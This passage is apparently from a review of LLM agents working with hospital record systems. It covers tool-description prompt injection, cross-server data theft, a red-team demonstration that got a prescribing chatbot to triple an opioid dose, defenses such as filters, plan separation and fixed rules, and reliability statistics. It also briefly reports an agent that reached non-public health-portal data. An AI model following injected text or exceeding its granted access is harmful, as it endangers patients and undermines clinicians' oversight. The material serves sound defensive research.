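Tests of attacks on tool choice mostly use general tool libraries. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) and *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) both consider an attacker who publishes a tool but cannot see the target agent or its other tools. Models are sensitive to wording, so the attacker in *Spoofing the Toolbox* refines the tool's description on a substitute model until that model tends to choose the tool, while keeping the text natural. A reviewer who looks only for suspicious commands could easily approve the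 description.

*MCPTox* (2025) tested hostile tool descriptions alongside the tools of 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded more than 72% of the time against the most vulnerable model, and every model refused less than 3% of the time. The requested actions used legitimate tools, so training models to reject offensive or dangerous content did little to help.

An earlier attack discussed in *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) succeeded in up to 81.2% of cases, but its tool descriptions were often long or openly commanding. When the researchers limited the descriptions' length, the success rate fell to 31%. A hospital could easily impose such a limit, but it would not stop a determined attacker for long. The paper then presents an attack with less conspicuous descriptions that changes both the chosen tool and one of its arguments.

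Connecting several servers to one agent adds another risk. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) compared agents that used MCP with agents connected to their tools in other ways. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of cases with MCP and 26.4% without it. The gap was widest for attacks that spread from one server to another, which succeeded in 61.3% of cases with MCP and 19.7% without it. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the study predates the July 2026 version of MCP.

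*MCPSecBench* (2025) reports even higher rates, and its attacks on the protocol succeeded every time on three platforms. Some of these were conventional network attacks, such as intercepting the connection, so the figure does not measure how easily hostile text misleads a model.

In *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a weather server with no access to the bank's server obtained a user's banking data by getting the assistant to fetch it and pass it on. An outside tool connected to the same agent as a patient record could obtain patient data in the same way. Such leaks are hard to detect because each step looks legitimate and only the overall flow of data reveals the theft (*MCP-38*, 2026).

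An agent can violate a patient's privacy without revealing anything in its answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tests whether agents open identifying information that they never disclose. The experiment covers nine tasks and 100 patients, with requests ranging from plain questions to false emergencies, and runs 22,000 trials per model and wording. Some of the tasks require only clinical data, so the agent has no reason to open the patient's identifiers.

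### Defenses and their cost

A defense can lower an agent's performance on ordinary work, so researchers also measure accuracy without an attack. Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defenses with one of their own. The table shows selected results for MDAgents with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.1% | 78.8% |
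| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore embedded instructions | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter that blocks suspicious records | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor, a filter that removes suspicious text | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Separate check of clinical judgments | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Training the model reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by far the most. Meta-SecAlign's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, and most attacks still worked. The drop was smaller when the model worked alone (from 83.2% to 76.5%), so training a model to ignore instructions in its input may interfere with how agents in a team respond to one another. This result comes from one trained model and doesn't show that all such training reduces accuracy this much.

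The filters reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. But the system gives no answer for a record that PromptGuard 2 blocks, so an attacker who can't change a patient's treatment might still be able to stop the agent from working on the patient's case.

The last defense in the table is the researchers' own. It relies on a curious result: when they asked a model that had followed a hostile passage to judge that passage separately against the patient's findings, it rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. The defense works in four steps after the system has reached a decision:

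1. A model separates the findings in the record, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. It checks whether any of the judgments supports the decision. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, it tests each judgment against the findings, without seeing the decision.
4. The software removes the unsupported judgments, and the system decides again.

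The check was less effective on free-text advice. In tests on *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 medical test cases, it lowered the share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Llama from 33.3% to 19.9% when the hostile text was in retrieved documents. The design also treats findings as evidence, so a forged laboratory result might pass the check and even support a false diagnosis.

The attackers in the table wrote their text once, without knowing which defense they faced, so the table may overstate how well all the defenses work. Sakib and colleagues also tested their own method against attackers who knew how it worked and against others who rewrote their text after seeing the system's answer. They report that it remained effective.

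### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Another approach is to limit what hostile text can do once the model has read it. Kearns describes CaMeL, a system that derives the sequence of steps from the user's request alone. Retrieved text can supply values for those steps but cannot add steps, and CaMeL tracks where each value may go. In AgentDojo, a general test of prompt injection, CaMeL solved most tasks with provable security but lost some usefulness.

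That loss could be greater in medicine, where a good plan often depends on what the record contains. An agent might open a chart to renew a prescription and find a note about a new allergy. It should then stop or investigate, but a fixed plan would allow that only if someone had foreseen such a note. CaMeL's separation also does not ensure that the retrieved values are correct.

*Think Twice Before You Act* introduces Tool-Guard, which checks a suspicious call before it runs. It divides the tools into groups and has the model plan again without the descriptions that may have influenced it. On AgentDojo and another general test, Tool-Guard reduced successful attacks to a negligible level and preserved the agent's usefulness, but used 1.5 times as many tokens. It also withstood attacks adapted to it. The researchers did not test it on clinical tasks.

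### Approved tools and divided agents

According to *MalTool* (2026), a malicious tool can do harm only if someone installs it, the agent selects it, and its code does something harmful. A list of approved tools can prevent installation. Kearns tested such a list as one part of a redesign of an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19.

In the original design, one agent had every tool. The new design divided the work among several agents, each with its own list of permitted tools and only the data it needed. It also had a filter for hostile text and built prompts on the server instead of in the user's browser. Kearns tested both designs with 40 attacks delivered through record fields and retrieved documents, using five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

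| Goal of the attack | Success, original design | Success, new design |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reported diagnosis | 58.8% | 40.0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 40.0% | 0% |

Much of the protection against tool misuse came from the list of tools. The new design stopped seven such attacks that had succeeded before. In six of them, the model still tried to make the forbidden call but the software blocked it, so this protection does not depend on the model recognizing an attack.

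But nothing in the list prevents a model from putting a false diagnosis in a report it is supposed to write. When the hostile text was in a field of the patient's record, attacks on the diagnosis succeeded 76.7% of the time before the redesign and 73.3% after. Kearns concludes that clinical results need a check that does not rely on a language model.

With the new design, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, although fewer crashes account for up to four of those 14 percentage points. Kearns changed everything at once, so the results don't show what each measure contributed. The original application was also poorly secured, so a well-built one might not gain as much. The attacks were fixed in advance and were not adapted to the new design.

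A tool can also change after it is approved. Kearns notes that the list of approved tools controls which tools an agent may call but would not detect a new description or altered behavior. The hospital could store the approved description and block the tool if the server sends a different one. This check would not affect ordinary tasks until the description changed, but it would not detect new code behind an unchanged description.

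### Attacks on working systems

There seems to be no public report of an attacker using hidden text to take over an agent in a hospital's record system. The closest documented case is a demonstration by the security firm Mindgard, which Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) made public. Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, the company behind a Utah pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. Mindgard's researchers attacked the chatbot directly, as users, by feeding it false regulatory news, and got it to triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin.

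Doctronic replied that the Utah system works differently, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026). It can only renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a list of 190, which does not include OxyContin. It cannot change a dose, and it checks prescriptions against outside databases. If this is accurate, the chatbot's text could not have become a prescription in Utah. Mindgard did not test that system and could not confirm or refute the company's account.

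Human approval does not fully protect against this attack either. SC Media reported that the altered dose could persist in a clinical note that the chatbot passed to a clinician for approval. A clinician who relied on the note would be checking the prescription against text that the attacker had influenced.

In another incident, an OpenAI agent was the intruder rather than the target when it accessed non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was carrying out a health research task.

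The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because few hospitals have given agents write access and a successful attack might look like an ordinary clinical error. Laboratory success rates don't give the risk to a hospital either. For a single attempt, that risk is:

P(harm) = P(hostile text reaches the agent) × P(agent follows it) × P(action passes all other checks)

Most of these experiments measure only how often an attack succeeds once the hostile text is in place. Sakib and colleagues put hostile text into every case they attacked and did not study how it would get into a record. A success rate of 50% therefore applies only to cases that contain hostile text, not to all of a hospital's patients.

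A low rate is not reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. At the 16.6% measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.166)^10 ≈ 84%

Repeated attempts with the same hostile text are not independent, so a model that resists the first may resist them all. But an attacker can rewrite the text after each failure. A hostile note usually affects one patient, while a hostile tool description reaches the agent in every session that loads it.

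## What probability and fixed rules can guarantee

A hospital that gives an agent real work needs to know how often the agent will complete a whole task correctly and whether it will do so every time. Test scores are averages and don't directly measure either, but simple arithmetic helps. Where the remaining risk is too high, software outside the model can block certain tool calls regardless of what the model writes.

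### Errors over many calls

Suppose a task takes n calls, each call is correct with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single wrong call spoils the task. Then:

P(task correct) = pⁿ

PhysicianBench tasks need 27 calls on average. For a chain of that length:

0.99^27 ≈ 76%

0.999^27 ≈ 97%

Raising the accuracy of each call from 99% to 99.9% therefore cuts the share of failed tasks from 24% to 3%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task an agent can complete with a given success rate s:

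n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its calls right can make at most five calls and still have a 95% chance of getting them all right. At 99.9%, it can make 51.

The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can notice a mistake and try again. In PhysicianBench, the agent program returned tool errors to the model as messages and stopped an attempt only after repeated failures, such as five identical errors in a row. If an agent noticed every failed call and its second try was also 99% reliable, both tries would fail only once in 10,000 calls, and a chain of 27 calls would succeed 99.7% of the time. Many calls are also optional. GPT-5.5 had the best score even though it made 41.9 calls per task on average.

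The 99.7% figure is too high if both tries fail for the same reason. A search under a code the hospital doesn't use returns nothing however often the agent repeats it, and without an error message the agent may not try again. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, though one model repeated 468 rejected commands along the way. They had much more trouble when nothing signaled that a step was missing.

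*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake still solved the task. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Working with a record server is closer to computer use, since the server can reject a malformed order but can't test whether the patient needed it. In the software and computer-use runs that failed, the last step looked correct 84.1% of the time.

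Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. Clustering makes recovery harder, but at the same overall error rate it also leaves more runs with no mistakes. If the chance of a mistake depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. At that rate, 43% of 27-step runs would have no mistakes, compared with 27% if errors were independent.

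A more serious problem for the formula is that accuracy can fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, which required no planning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but had lost the correct total in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, models made more new mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The accuracy a hospital measures on short tasks may therefore not hold for long ones.

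### Repeated runs of the same task

For repeated attempts at the same task, the two measures are pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all of them succeed). *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

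Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Pass@k is useful when someone can tell which attempt succeeded, as a programmer can by running tests. An agent that writes to a patient's record changes it with every attempt, so three attempts at a prescription could leave three prescriptions. Pass^k is more relevant for that kind of work.

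Liu and colleagues ran each of the 100 PhysicianBench tasks three times. GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 46.3%, a pass@3 of 57.4% and a pass^3 of 28.0%. The paper does not report how many tasks it completed once or twice, but the three scores are enough to reconstruct those counts. A pass@1 of 46.3% means 139 successes in 300 runs. The 28 tasks completed every time account for 84 of these, leaving 55. Only one split fits both this remainder and the pass@3 score: 21 tasks with two successes and 13 with one. The table gives the same reconstruction for Claude Opus 4.6.

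| Successful runs out of three | GPT-5.5, reconstructed | Claude Opus 4.6, reconstructed | GPT-5.5, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 28 tasks | 18 tasks | 9.9 tasks |
| Two | 21 tasks | 12 tasks | 34.5 tasks |
| One | 13 tasks | 17 tasks | 40.1 tasks |
| None | 38 tasks | 53 tasks | 15.5 tasks |

By direct count, GPT-5.5 completed 62 of the 100 tasks at least once, so its pass@3 should be 62%. The published 57.4% can't be a direct count, because a share of 100 tasks would be a whole number. It fits a plug-in estimate, which treats the success rate in the three runs as the task's true success rate:

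[28 × 1 + 21 × (1 − (1/3)³) + 13 × (1 − (2/3)³)] ÷ 100 ≈ 57.4%

The paper gives the direct formula for pass@3 and a plug-in formula for pass^3, but the published scores fit the plug-in formula for pass@3 and the direct one for pass^3. The plug-in formula would put pass^3 at 34.7%, not the published 28%. On the benchmark's website, Liu and colleagues define pass^3 as the share of tasks in which all three runs succeed, which agrees with the 28%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis agents, avoids this confusion by counting both measures directly from three attempts.

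GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task were equally hard, its 46.3% success rate per run would have produced only 9.9% (0.463³), so its success depends heavily on the task. The 38 tasks it never completed account for 114 of its 161 failed runs, so rerunning a failed task would usually produce another failure. But three successes are weak evidence that a task is safe to hand over, because an agent with an 80% chance of success would succeed in all three runs about half the time.

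Repeating tasks more times reveals larger differences between models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, with tools that changed customer and staff records.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Opus led Kimi by nine percentage points on single attempts and by 30 on pass^20, the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts. Qwen completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, a figure that could mislead readers if reported without pass^20. None of these tasks was medical, but a hospital could repeat its own tests 20 times.

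### What a test without failures shows

An agent that makes no dangerous mistake in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no failures in 300 tests, the limit on the error rate is about 1%. At that rate, an agent that wrote 500 orders a day would get about five wrong. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The same formula gives the 5% limit for dangerous prescriptions in MIRA's sample of 56 patients.

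The tests must also be independent, but MedAgentBench's 300 tasks come from only 10 templates. If each template counted as one test, a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. The true limit is between 1% and 26%, depending on how similar the tasks in a template are.

Only tests that could reveal a specific kind of mistake help estimate how often an agent makes it. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only three of the 300 MedAgentBench tasks require a medication order. Three successes out of three are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%, so a perfect score on the whole benchmark would be little evidence that an agent prescribes safely. The researchers added 15 potassium and magnesium tasks to study such errors. If an agent passed all 18 tasks and they were independent, the limit would fall to about 15%.

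### Rules outside the model

Testing can't practically rule out very rare errors, but a fixed rule can block certain errors every time, though it guarantees only the property it checks. The rule runs in ordinary software between the model and the record, so it applies even if the model has misread the task or followed malicious instructions in a note.

| Check | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
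|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Required arguments are present and have the right type | A correctly formatted value may be wrong |
| Read-only credentials | The agent cannot use them to change the record | A clinician may act on a wrong answer |
| Access token tied to one patient | The server refuses calls about anyone else | The order may be wrong for that patient |
| Dose limit | No single order exceeds the maximum for the drug | The dose may be unnecessary, too low or too high for this patient |
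| Duplicate protection | Repeating the same request does not create a second order | The agent may write a new request for the same treatment |
| Clinician confirmation | No order takes effect until a person approves it | The person may miss the error |

These guarantees hold only if the software works correctly and the agent has no way around it. A read-only token for the record API does not protect the record if the agent also has a browser logged in as a doctor.

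A dose limit needs a drug code, an amount and a unit that the software can read. It would not have applied to the free-text ondansetron order that Chen and colleagues' agent missed. The software should reject such an order or send it to a person. A limit on single orders also does not cap the total dose. With a maximum of 40 milliequivalents of potassium, two orders of 30 would both pass, so the rule has to add up everything the patient is due to receive over a set period.

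To prevent duplicates, the application can give each intended order its own identifier and have the server ignore any repeat of that identifier. This prevents a duplicate when an order is resent after a lost connection. It does not help if the agent has no record of its first potassium order and places another, because the new order gets a new identifier. A broader rule could block any second potassium order within a few hours, but it would also block a second dose that the patient needs.

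Software can also check the order of the agent's steps. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) converts written instructions for a clinical agent into rules that software can enforce. One rule limits each session to a single patient. Another blocks a write call unless the patient has already appeared in a tool's output during the session. But if the agent opens the wrong patient's chart at the start and keeps working in it, every later call will pass both rules.

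Rules that define which actions are allowed are usually safer than rules based on signs of danger. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, a simple scan for suspicious text missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions. Most of those actions were destructive operations on files, data or databases, and 75% were irreversible. An agent that has no delete tool, and no other program that can delete data, cannot delete anything however it words the command.

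Such checks need not slow the agent down much. In tests of *ClinGuard* (2026), a system of fixed rules for clinical agents, the rule checks took less than 1% of each transaction's time. The system doesn't authorize a change if it can't confirm which version of the rules applies or can't log the action.

### Access tokens tied to one patient

An access token is a temporary credential that an application sends with each request. HL7's *SMART App Launch* (2023) describes how a record system issues these tokens and limits them with scopes, short codes for what the holder may do. A set of scopes for the potassium task could look like this:

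```
patient/Observation.rs
patient/MedicationRequest.crs
```

The word before the slash sets whose records the token covers. The FHIR resource type comes after the slash, followed by letters for the permitted actions: create, read, update, delete and search. This token lets the agent find laboratory results and look up or add prescriptions, but not update or delete any. An older version of the standard had a single "write" permission for creating, updating and deleting.

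The scopes do not name the patient, so in a 2021 draft of HL7's guide *SMART App Launch*, the record system must establish which patient is in context when it grants a patient-level scope. It sends that patient's identifier along with the token. If a doctor starts the agent from the chart of patient 23, the token covers only patient 23. If the model then copies the number wrongly and asks for patient 32, the server refuses the request. Testing could not give the same assurance, because it only estimates how often the model copies numbers wrongly.

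This protection depends on the scope's prefix. A scope that starts with `user/` covers every record the doctor can open, and one that starts with `system/` covers everything the hospital has configured for an automated service. An agent that works through a list of patients overnight, with no doctor to open each chart, would normally use a system scope and so lose the one-patient limit. *SMART Permission Tickets*, an unofficial draft, proposes tickets that limit the scopes a server can grant. Each of its current ticket types covers a single patient. A ticket can also leave out a whole type of record, such as clinical notes, so that a person has to review those before release.

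Scopes can allow more than the task requires. In HL7's example, an app that only needs to add blood pressure readings gets permission to add any observation. A hospital can narrow read access to laboratory results, but HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* notes that such a scope covers every matching record, even one that also belongs to another category. A wildcard scope such as `patient/*.rs` includes types of data that the hospital adds later, for example genetic results. Hospitals may also find it harder to get scopes for writing than for reading. According to *ClinGuard*, record vendors have broadly standardized read access, but permissions for actions such as placing orders are less standardized.

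### A wrong order that passes the checks

Suppose a doctor gives the agent MedAgentBench's potassium task for patient 23, with a threshold of 3.5. The agent searches under the hospital's main potassium code and finds a result of 3.2 from six in the morning, which calls for 30 milliequivalents. It writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "fhir_medication_request_create",
  "arguments": {
    "patient": "23",
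    "medication": "potassium chloride",
    "dose_value": 30,
    "dose_unit": "mEq",
    "route": "oral"
  }
}
```

But at 9:30 a nurse ran a second sample on a blood gas analyzer, which records potassium under a different code. That result was 4.4, so the patient no longer needs potassium.

The call has every required argument in the right format. The agent has permission to create prescriptions, and the token belongs to patient 23. The dose is below the limit of 40, and there is no earlier potassium order to duplicate. The calculation is correct for a level of 3.2. The order passes every automatic check, and only the clinician asked to confirm it might stop it.

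A hospital could add a rule requiring a search under all its potassium codes before any replacement order. This would prevent the error from happening again, but someone has to think of the problem first. The fixed rules in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) also limit what an agent connected to medical devices can access and do, but they don't show that an action is clinically appropriate.

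In tests, agents also make valid calls that produce wrong results. Li and colleagues found that in an average of 10.3% of the failed runs they analyzed, the agent's write call went through but left the records in the wrong state, for example by updating the wrong record. The share was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 27.8% for OpenAI's older o3-pro.

### How well people catch errors

Asking a clinician to confirm each order reduces the risk only as far as the clinician notices what is wrong:

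P(wrong order takes effect) = P(wrong order passes the rules) × P(clinician approves it, if it is wrong)

If 1% of an agent's orders are wrong and clinicians catch half of those, one order in 200 will still be wrong. Clinicians confirming the orders would see about 99 correct ones for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

The best-known evidence comes from hospital software that predates language-model agents. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them is often right. But clinicians who dismiss dozens of unhelpful alerts a day may also dismiss an important one.

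A confirmation step works better if it requires more than a click. Jason Adelman and colleagues compared two versions in a randomized trial, *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (2013). They counted orders that a clinician withdrew within minutes and then placed for someone else, a sign that the first patient was the wrong one. A message asking clinicians to verify the patient's identity lowered the odds of these reorders by 16%, and having them type in identifying details lowered the odds by about 40%. Even the typing requirement left most of these errors in place, and it adds time to every order.

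Advice from software can also make people's decisions worse. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Kate Goddard and colleagues combined studies of clinical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. A clinician who confirms an agent's order is in a similar position, because the agent has already proposed an answer.

The contents of the confirmation screen therefore matter a great deal. If it shows only the agent's summary, "potassium 3.2, replace with 30 mEq", the clinician has no reason to object. If software fetches all of the day's potassium results directly from the record, the 4.4 will appear next to the order. The hospital can also require confirmation only for orders that could do serious harm, so that clinicians see fewer requests and have more time for each.

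The application must then carry out exactly the order that the clinician approved. *ClinGuard* enforces this with a hash, a short value calculated from the action. Its connector to the record system accepts only actions with an authorized hash, so if the model changes the dose after approval, the hash no longer matches and the connector rejects the order.

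## What is known from hospitals that use these agents

So far, hospitals have mostly let these agents read records or draft orders for a clinician to sign. Companies have announced agents that do more, but the main published measurements come from assistants that search and summarize a patient's record.

### Products and plans

Most of the recent announcements involve Epic, whose record system many large US hospitals use. The table covers Epic's own agents and the outside agents that connect to it, as of December 2026.

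| Product | Status | What the agent can reach | Can it write? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare with Epic | Available since September 2026 | Notes, medications, diagnoses, visits and laboratory results | No | The hospital enables it, and each clinician signs in to Epic |
| Ergo Visit | Pilot since August 2026 | The chart and the conversation during the visit | It drafts notes and orders | The clinician reviews the drafts |
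| Agent Factory Connectors | Announced in October 2026 | Outside apps that developers connect | It can perform tasks in those apps | The health system decides which apps connect |
| Incoming MCP connections | Planned for 2027 | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | The health system or the patient, according to Epic |

OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists seven launch partners, including HCA Healthcare and Boston Children's Hospital. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, a hospital first tries the connection on synthetic records, and an administrator then chooses which staff may use it. The agent cannot place orders, send messages to patients or update a record.

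Clinicians give the patient's full name or record number in their question, so the connection does not seem to be limited to one patient. The model could therefore open the chart of another patient with the same name if the clinician has access to it.

OpenAI's evidence comes from its own evaluation, in which physicians rated answers for 27 clinical uses. They judged 99.1% of the answers safe across 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39. The rate was lowest for reviews of medication history and safety, at 97.9%, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians did not judge the answer safe in about six of those 284 tasks. A safe answer can still be incomplete. OpenAI gave no usage or error figures from the seven partners when it announced the connection.

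Ergo Visit also prepares orders. It listens to the conversation, shows relevant parts of the chart and drafts the paperwork. Hughes (2026) reports in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using it on August 3, 2026, according to Epic, and that five physicians elsewhere are also testing it. After one Ochsner clinician spoke with a patient recovering from open-heart surgery, the software drafted orders for the ointments and medications the two had discussed.

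Epic presents such cases as evidence of the tool's value but does not report how many drafts clinicians corrected or how many orders the software missed. Missed orders matter because a clinician used to finding orders ready may not notice when one is missing.

Epic's Connectors let its agents get information from other companies' apps and perform tasks there, according to Landi's *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026). Connectors work with Epic's three assistants (Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing) and with agents that hospitals build themselves in Agent Factory. Early adopters use Agent Factory now, and Epic plans a wide release in 2027. ECU Health used it to build an agent that summarizes requests to transfer patients. Epic says the agent saves an estimated 20 hours a week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI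 ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*.

*Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's Showroom from March 2027. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, said the company would also build incoming MCP connections, through which other companies' agents could reach Epic's software. She did not give a month for these incoming connections or say which functions they would offer, so it's too early to say whether an outside agent will be able to place an order through them.

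Other companies are starting with administrative work. In November 2026, Amazon made agents that manage appointments and prescription refills generally available, with a link to Epic, according to Pennic (2026), in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*. OpenAI is testing agents that operate record systems and insurers' portals through the screen. Landi (2026) reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that its partners include CVS Health and Cigna, and that the tasks include referrals and prior authorizations.

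### An early app for patients

*LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an iPhone app for patients, one of the first apps in which a model chose FHIR resources by function call. The model, GPT-4, received a list of the patient's records, each with its type, name and date, and requested the ones it needed. To keep the list short, the software included only the latest entry for each laboratory test and diagnosis. A patient who asked whether her potassium was falling would therefore have had no earlier value to compare.

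Five physicians each asked a language-model app seven questions about each of six synthetic patients and rated the 210 answers. The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 5 overall and 4 for the question about recent laboratory values. Ratings for that question covered the whole scale, largely because the model often failed to retrieve the relevant results. About a fifth of the English summaries of a patient's conditions omitted some conditions, in no consistent pattern. The app worked well enough to justify further study, but no patients took part, so the results don't show whether a patient would have noticed a missing diagnosis.

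### Three assistants in daily use

Three hospitals have published figures on assistants that staff use with real records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR at Stanford. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) covers an assistant at Duke, and *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) covers one at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels.

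| | ChatEHR | Scout | Saint-Luc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the data | The user, by type and date | The agent | Mostly fixed rules |
| Period in 2025 | First three months from September 9 | September 22 to December 31 | May 8 to October 13 |
| Users | 1,075 | 213 | 1,028 |
| Reported use | 23,000 sessions | 6,641 queries | 14,910 conversations |
| Feedback | From about 5% of users | On 4.2% of queries | On 5.8% of answers (pilot only) |
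| Positive feedback | About two thirds | 62.5% | 53.2% (pilot only) |

Of the three, only Scout chooses among tools for searching the record. If a doctor asks how a drug affected a laboratory value, Scout can look up when the patient received the drug and then search for results from that period. Each claim in its answer links to the source.

Gao and colleagues tested Scout in a randomized trial with 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties. Each person completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. The cases came from real charts, and the tasks resembled the participants' normal work, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting of cancer specialists. Participants using Scout had to verify its output before submitting their work. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which had involved Scout.

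The average time fell 37.6%, from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 10, completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.61. This rules out the half-point loss the researchers had set as their limit, but doesn't show that Scout made the work more accurate. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout, perhaps because they had not found the information themselves.

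At Saint-Luc, the assistant runs the model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own computers. It always receives the patient's allergies, diagnoses, medications and immunizations, along with up to 20 documents from the hospital's record. The model can also call a search tool for medical literature. A clinician starts the assistant from a patient's chart, and Epic ties the access token to that patient and to the clinician's role.

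Griot and colleagues published every comment from a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, and some describe failures also seen in the sandbox tests. The assistant left pathology results out of a summary because the hospital had not indexed them correctly in FHIR. It also misread parts of a bleeding-risk score. It did not recognize active bleeding, one of the score's items, although it had found the raw data. In another case, it seemed to confuse preventive doses of a blood thinner with the higher doses used for treatment.

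ChatEHR has grown the most. By July 2026, it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Its software puts the selected part of the record directly into the model's input, so Stanford's results provide little evidence about how models choose tools. They do show how often a model makes mistakes when it doesn't have to search for the data.

### How reliable the error counts are

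Shah and colleagues checked 719 ChatEHR summaries with an automated method that splits each summary into individual claims and compares them with the record. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. People who reviewed errors from the earlier pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and wrong assumptions about the treatment plan.

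The true number may be lower. At Duke, Gao and colleagues used a similar method with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and then checked every claim in five of Scout's outputs by hand. The judge had marked 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of these were supported after all. Two more were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining four included outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong category. If the same share of false alarms applied at Stanford, the average would fall to about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary:

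2.33 × 6 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.8

This is only a rough guide, because it applies a sample of five outputs to another hospital's summaries. The count could also be too low, because the method checks what the assistant wrote and can miss a relevant result that the assistant left out.

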